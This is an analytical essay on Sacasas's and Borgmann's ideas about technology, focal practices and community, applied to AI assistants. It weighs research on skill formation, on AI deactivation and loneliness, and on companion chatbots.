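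Maya could catch ChatGPT's mistakes because she had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting. Rousse and Scapini recognise that beginners lack this experience. They cite research in which AI reduced employment most at entry level, where people have usually acquired such judgment, though they note that the explanation is still disputed. They propose apprenticeships in which a novice accountant does some of the work by hand and learns from a mentor to recognise the AI's errors. In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, Sacasas compares outsourced thinking to an athlete who has a machine do the drills and so never reaches the exciting parts of the game. All three agree that beginners need practice of their own. Sacasas differs from Rousse and Scapini over how much of that practice AI can safely take over, and experiments so far haven't settled the question.

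The evidence on beginners is not encouraging. Shen and Tamkin found their largest gap on debugging questions, and people need to be good at debugging to review AI-written code. Working developers are more positive. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work centred on AI agents. But the survey relies on self-reports, and developers can finish a task with AI without learning to do it themselves.

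In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026), who followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, argues that those who use AI to practise better can submit the same work as those who use it to avoid practising. Yao's results fit the idea that contests which ban AI admit the first group and exclude the second. Most workplaces have no such contest. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), data on AI use mainly capture people applying skills they already have, and provide little evidence of whether newcomers are acquiring any. Current data therefore don't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, but they also make it hard to rule out.

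### A tool or an environment

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, published three weeks after *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas calls AI an environment and says that it changes even careful users. He denies that people can stand back from an AI assistant and decide what to give it, which is an assumption behind the argument so far. He relies on McLuhan, who held that a medium alters people's perception whatever they use it for, and on Illich's later work, which he reads as saying that people cannot stand outside a system and control it as they would a tool.

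This is hard to reconcile with Sacasas's method. His four questions and his thresholds of delegation require a person to judge what to hand over. If AI has already altered that person's judgment, the answers are suspect, and many delegations that each seem harmless may together produce a change that nobody chose.

He offers little evidence for the stronger claim. He cites a reader at a company with 600,000 employees, who thinks the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one, and a computer scientist who told him over lunch that he could feel his own judgment shifting. The experiments offer some evidence against the claim, since people who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI, and the Turkish tutor prevented most of the harm. But the researchers measured test scores, usually within minutes, while Sacasas is concerned with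 changes in perception over years. He also says that confidence in one's own vigilance probably makes matters worse. The overconfidence of the students in Turkey makes this a reasonable worry, but his argument leaves a user who really hasn't changed no way to persuade him.

In a reader's comment on *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, a former master's student of Borgmann's suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Borgmann often invoked what he called the Churchill Principle. When Parliament debated how to rebuild the bombed House of Commons in 1943, Winston Churchill remarked that people shape their buildings and then their buildings shape them. Since willpower is limited, people should use their calmer moments to arrange their surroundings well, so that they don't have to choose well every time. The student applies this to language models and complains that private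 firms are putting the models into people's surroundings without asking.

On this view, people should ask Sacasas's questions about a whole household or classroom as well as about each use of a tool. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, he quotes a *New Yorker* article about a sixth-grader whose school laptop shows her the offer "Help me write" whenever she begins an essay. She dismisses the offer, but others keep appearing. If her school could switch them off, she would not have to refuse them with every essay.

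## Focal practices, community and the objections

Sacasas thinks people who lose skills also have less to offer one another. In the Connective Tissue interview *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he credits Illich with the idea that people should become capable in order to help each other rather than to manage alone. His example comes from the writer Douglas Rushkoff. Someone who needs a drill can buy one or ask to borrow a neighbour's, and the neighbour may come over and help. The two then share a small memory, and Sacasas thinks enough of these memories make a community people can rely on.

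A power drill is hardly a focal thing, and the neighbours meet only because one of them lacks something. Their meeting depends on need as well as skill, since one neighbour has to know how to use a drill and the other must have no easier option. An AI assistant is an easier option for almost any question someone might otherwise take to a neighbour.

Sacasas draws on Borgmann to explain the value of working together in The Convivial Society's *Baking Bread, Finding Meaning* (2020). He wrote it when so many Americans in quarantine were baking that he had searched the shops for yeast for about a month without success. Baking takes physical effort and patience, people get better at it, and they can bake with someone they love or give the loaf away. Sacasas adds that such practices reward people in proportion to what they give up, such as time or pride. He grants that some people hate baking and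 says that no one needs to fill a whole life with focal practices. The yeast shortage suggests that many people wanted to bake, but they were stuck at home with few alternatives, so it is weak evidence of what they would choose in an ordinary week.

Most of his other examples are domestic. He tells The Examined Life about people who wash dishes by hand because it gives them fifteen or twenty minutes to think, and about young couples who have good conversations while one washes and the other dries. When his children first wanted to help with dinner, he was a little frustrated because they slowed him down. Then he realised that cooking gave him time to talk with his daughter and teach her something.

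Sacasas finds the point easiest to see in caring for the very young and the very old, where he thinks the labour is often the purpose. A gadget can monitor a baby and a chatbot can keep an old person company, but he considers it a privilege to carry such burdens for one another. His host, Kenny Primrose, concedes that a machine that stopped old people feeling lonely would in some sense solve the problem, and can only say that something about it doesn't sit right. This case is harder for Sacasas than the example of the dishes, because an old person whose family never visits can't choose their company over a chatbot's.

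Sacasas worries about meals that arrive on the doorstep without the customer seeing anyone. He thinks people who meet only people like themselves lose the ability to get along with anyone else. He shares Illich's hope in hospitality, and he named a table when someone at a conference asked him for an ideal technology.

### The good life in a neutral society

In *Baking Bread, Finding Meaning*, Sacasas uses a political argument from Borgmann to explain why, if shared effort is so rewarding, people often don't choose it without encouragement. A liberal democracy tries not to tell its citizens how to live. It relies on technology to give them opportunities, and this seems neutral because citizens can use those opportunities as they like. Borgmann argues that technology also brings "a definite vision of the good society," and a dubious one. Aagaard (2024), in *Nemt, bekvemt og meningsløst*, a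 Danish introduction to Borgmann, identifies this vision as consumption.

For example, once everyone in a family can microwave a dinner in three minutes whenever it suits them, eating together takes planning that it didn't take before. No law requires them to eat separately, but the microwave makes one way of living easier than another, and people may not notice because nobody chose it for them.

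This is a good argument that technology can favour a way of life, but a weaker argument that technology imposes one, since plenty of families with microwaves still eat together. It also leaves open who should decide how people live. Sacasas accepts that people hold competing ideas of the good life, which is partly why he wants small communities to discuss these questions.

### Evidence on AI use and loneliness

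In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom had used it chiefly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They also blocked the main services in participants' browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met people in person more often, while their working hours did not change significantly. If AI had been saving people time that they then spent with friends, giving it up should have made them lonelier.

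Some respondents had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot, which is much like borrowing the drill. But only 7.7% of the written responses explicitly mentioned turning to people this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life.

The effect is small, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant improvement in mood or general well-being. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. More of the one-day group also dropped out, but adjusting for this gave similar estimates. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, so it is less likely to be a brief novelty effect.

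By contrast, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, the benefit continued over a week. It seemed to come mainly from users feeling heard.

Sacasas's argument has to allow for this real benefit. But he describes community as people who can call on one another, and a chatbot can relieve loneliness without adding anyone to call on. It might even remove a reason to go out and meet people, though a three-week trial gives little support to that fear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who chatted with a companion every day did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from people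 who played word games, and after one and two weeks they felt more desire to connect with others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in whether people typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal, impersonal or open. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. The research questions in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on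 ChatGPT* (2025), also only compare one kind of chatbot or conversation with another.

Fang and colleagues also found that the heaviest users were lonelier and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The researchers surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person contact only at that survey, and just 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for it.

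Zhang and colleagues point out that if a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends lose his company too, even if they never use AI. None of these studies could measure that loss, because the researchers recruited separate individuals and asked them about their own lives. To learn what happens to a household or a street, researchers would need to assign whole households or streets and question everyone in them. Two weeks is long enough to count conversations, but finding out whether neighbours will help in a crisis would take years. The experiments also don't test whether focal practices build community, because nobody assigned participants to cook or bake together.

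### What Sacasas recommends

When parents ask Sacasas about screens, he tells them to start with the good they want for their children. A limit on its own seems arbitrary to a child, but parents who know what they want can ask whether a device helps. His own family walks among trees, reads a lot, cooks together and turns down some activities so the household doesn't have to run like a machine. He grew up in a city and has had to learn the names of plants and animals to teach them to his children. His approach is close to Borgmann's advice that parents begin with something they already love.

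A family can do only so much if every other child in the class has a phone. Sacasas therefore suggests that people make some of these decisions in schools, churches and neighbourhoods, where they have more influence than they would alone against a corporation. His model is the Amish, Christian communities in North America that refuse many modern technologies. He says they let a few members try a new technology in a limited way, and then decide together whether to accept, restrict or refuse it. He tells Connective Tissue that a community is like an ecosystem, where a new species can change everything else.

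The Amish can do this because they live in small groups, largely agree on what they want to preserve and accept the community's authority. Sacasas admits that most people have none of these advantages, so they must make these choices while still building the communities they need. A school could still copy the trial period, for instance by allowing AI assistants in one class for a term and comparing the pupils' unaided work with that of a class without them. Collective decisions also bind people who voted against them, and Sacasas says little about how a community should treat those members.

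*Your AI Is Not a Tool* takes another remedy from Illich. If AI changes how people perceive, as Sacasas argues, teaching them facts about media isn't enough. They need to train their perception "in an ascetical mode," through regular self-discipline. Illich thought that people had to recover the use of their senses before they could overcome a technological obstacle to friendship, and this link strikes Sacasas because he thinks digital media have damaged social life as well as knowledge. Sacasas doesn't describe any exercises. Learning to tell one bird from another would presumably count, but it is hard to say what successful training would look like.

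### Whose work, and whose past

Borgmann's family around the stove divided the work, though not necessarily fairly. Miller points out that home cooking took a lot of mostly unpaid time, which people expected women to give. Sacasas himself acknowledges that caring roles have often gone to one sex, sometimes unjustly. Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, which he cites again here, complicates the objection, because if household appliances often failed to save time, replacing the hearth didn't necessarily free the woman who tended it.

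The philosopher Diane Michelfelder criticizes the way Borgmann classifies objects. According to Aagaard, she thinks he looks too much at devices and too little at how people experience them, especially how women do. Women in the American Midwest used the telephone, a device by Borgmann's definition, to look after one another. Friends can also use a stereo to share songs that matter to them. Michelfelder would rather divide objects by whether they make caring relationships possible.

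Borgmann responded in his "Reply to My Critics" (2000), which Aagaard summarises. He acknowledged her criticism and suggested that people might use the same technology in a relational or an individualistic way, with only the second fitting the device paradigm. He concluded that which way applies depends on what else people do. Phone calls separate people when they replace visits and letters, and strengthen ties when they connect people who live far apart. This is a substantial concession, because it means nobody can tell whether an object harms community just by examining it. The concession doesn't settle who does the work, though. Sacasas's example of couples at the sink suggests that people should share it, but if one person is washing every dish, a dishwasher may do more for the household.

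The second complaint is that Borgmann is nostalgic. Miller thinks he often assumes that a practice that worked well in the past will work well now. Aagaard admires Borgmann but calls him ultraconservative. When Aagaard was young, CDs were expensive and awkward to change, so he played whole albums and came to love songs he would otherwise have skipped. To him the CD resembles a focal thing compared with a streaming service, but Borgmann considered it a perfect example of a device. If each generation misses whatever it grew up with, people's testimony about what they have lost to technology is weaker evidence than Borgmann needs.

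Sacasas denies that he wants to return to the past and asks how life can get better now that many people have plenty but are still unhappy. Borgmann was also more forward-looking than his examples suggest. Aagaard reports that Borgmann, in his last publication in 2023, welcomed organic farming, craftwork and cities where residents can reach work and shops within fifteen minutes on foot or by bicycle. These replies answer the charge that the two men want to restore the past, but they don't show that each old practice the men praise is worth the effort today.

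### Devices that support shared practices

Borgmann himself said that a modern running shoe supports the practice of running, and Aagaard adds that a cook still needs skill and patience with an induction hob. Miller defends even the microwave, noting that it helps people cook when they lack the money or space for an oven. *Human Values and Digital Work*, an ethnography of an information technology firm with about 300 employees, describes the microwave as part of a family's wider cooking. It also concludes from the firm's daily life that digital devices can have focal aspects. One workplace can't show how common this is, but it does show that people needn't use a device in the disengaged way that Borgmann describes.

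Aagaard applies a test that Borgmann proposed in 2007. People in a focal practice can often say that there is nowhere they would rather be, no one they would rather be with and nothing they would rather be doing, and that they will remember it. Aagaard thinks a family watching an international football match on television might say the same. If so, even television, Borgmann's favourite example of an empty pastime, can sometimes bring people together.

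Larry Hickman, a philosopher in the tradition of John Dewey, concludes that Borgmann is an essentialist, someone who reduces a device's many uses to one fixed property. In *Revisiting Philosophical Tools for Technological Culture*, he writes that tools have tended to be "multivalent beyond our expectations." The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg also accuses Borgmann of essentialism. Borgmann's concession to Michelfelder answers much of this criticism, as does Sacasas's habit of asking what a tool does in a particular household. But the criticism applies more strongly to Sacasas's claim that AI alters people however carefully they use it.

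Hickman also wants to test focal practices and drop the ones that don't serve common goals. Miller reports Borgmann's reply that testing a value requires a higher value that isn't being tested. Borgmann is right that an experiment can't prove friendship is worth having. But people who already want friendship can find out whether cooking together helps them get it, and Borgmann himself once asked for social research on focal practices.

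### Who is free to choose

Sacasas knows from experience as a working parent that cooking at the end of the day can be a burden. He acknowledges that some people have much less freedom than others to choose the harder way, and says society should give more people that choice, but in the interview he doesn't explain how. Someone with two jobs or a chronic illness may need the ready meal to have any energy left for the children, and advice to value the process doesn't give them more time. Borgmann's defence of focal practices is least useful to these people unless someone else can share the work.

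It is also unclear how private choices could change what companies build. Sacasas accepts regulation but says that people have to decide how to live tomorrow morning, before any law passes, and that a wider change may take generations. He cites Google Glass, the computerised spectacles that met a public backlash about a decade ago, as a technology that people refused even though its promoters called it inevitable. He also mentions the explanation that the product wasn't good enough, and says that newer smart glasses may be doing better. Companies can also add AI to products that people already use. Sacasas told Connective Tissue that Gmail had begun offering to summarise his conversations and complete his sentences, and that he had to search the settings to find out how to stop it.
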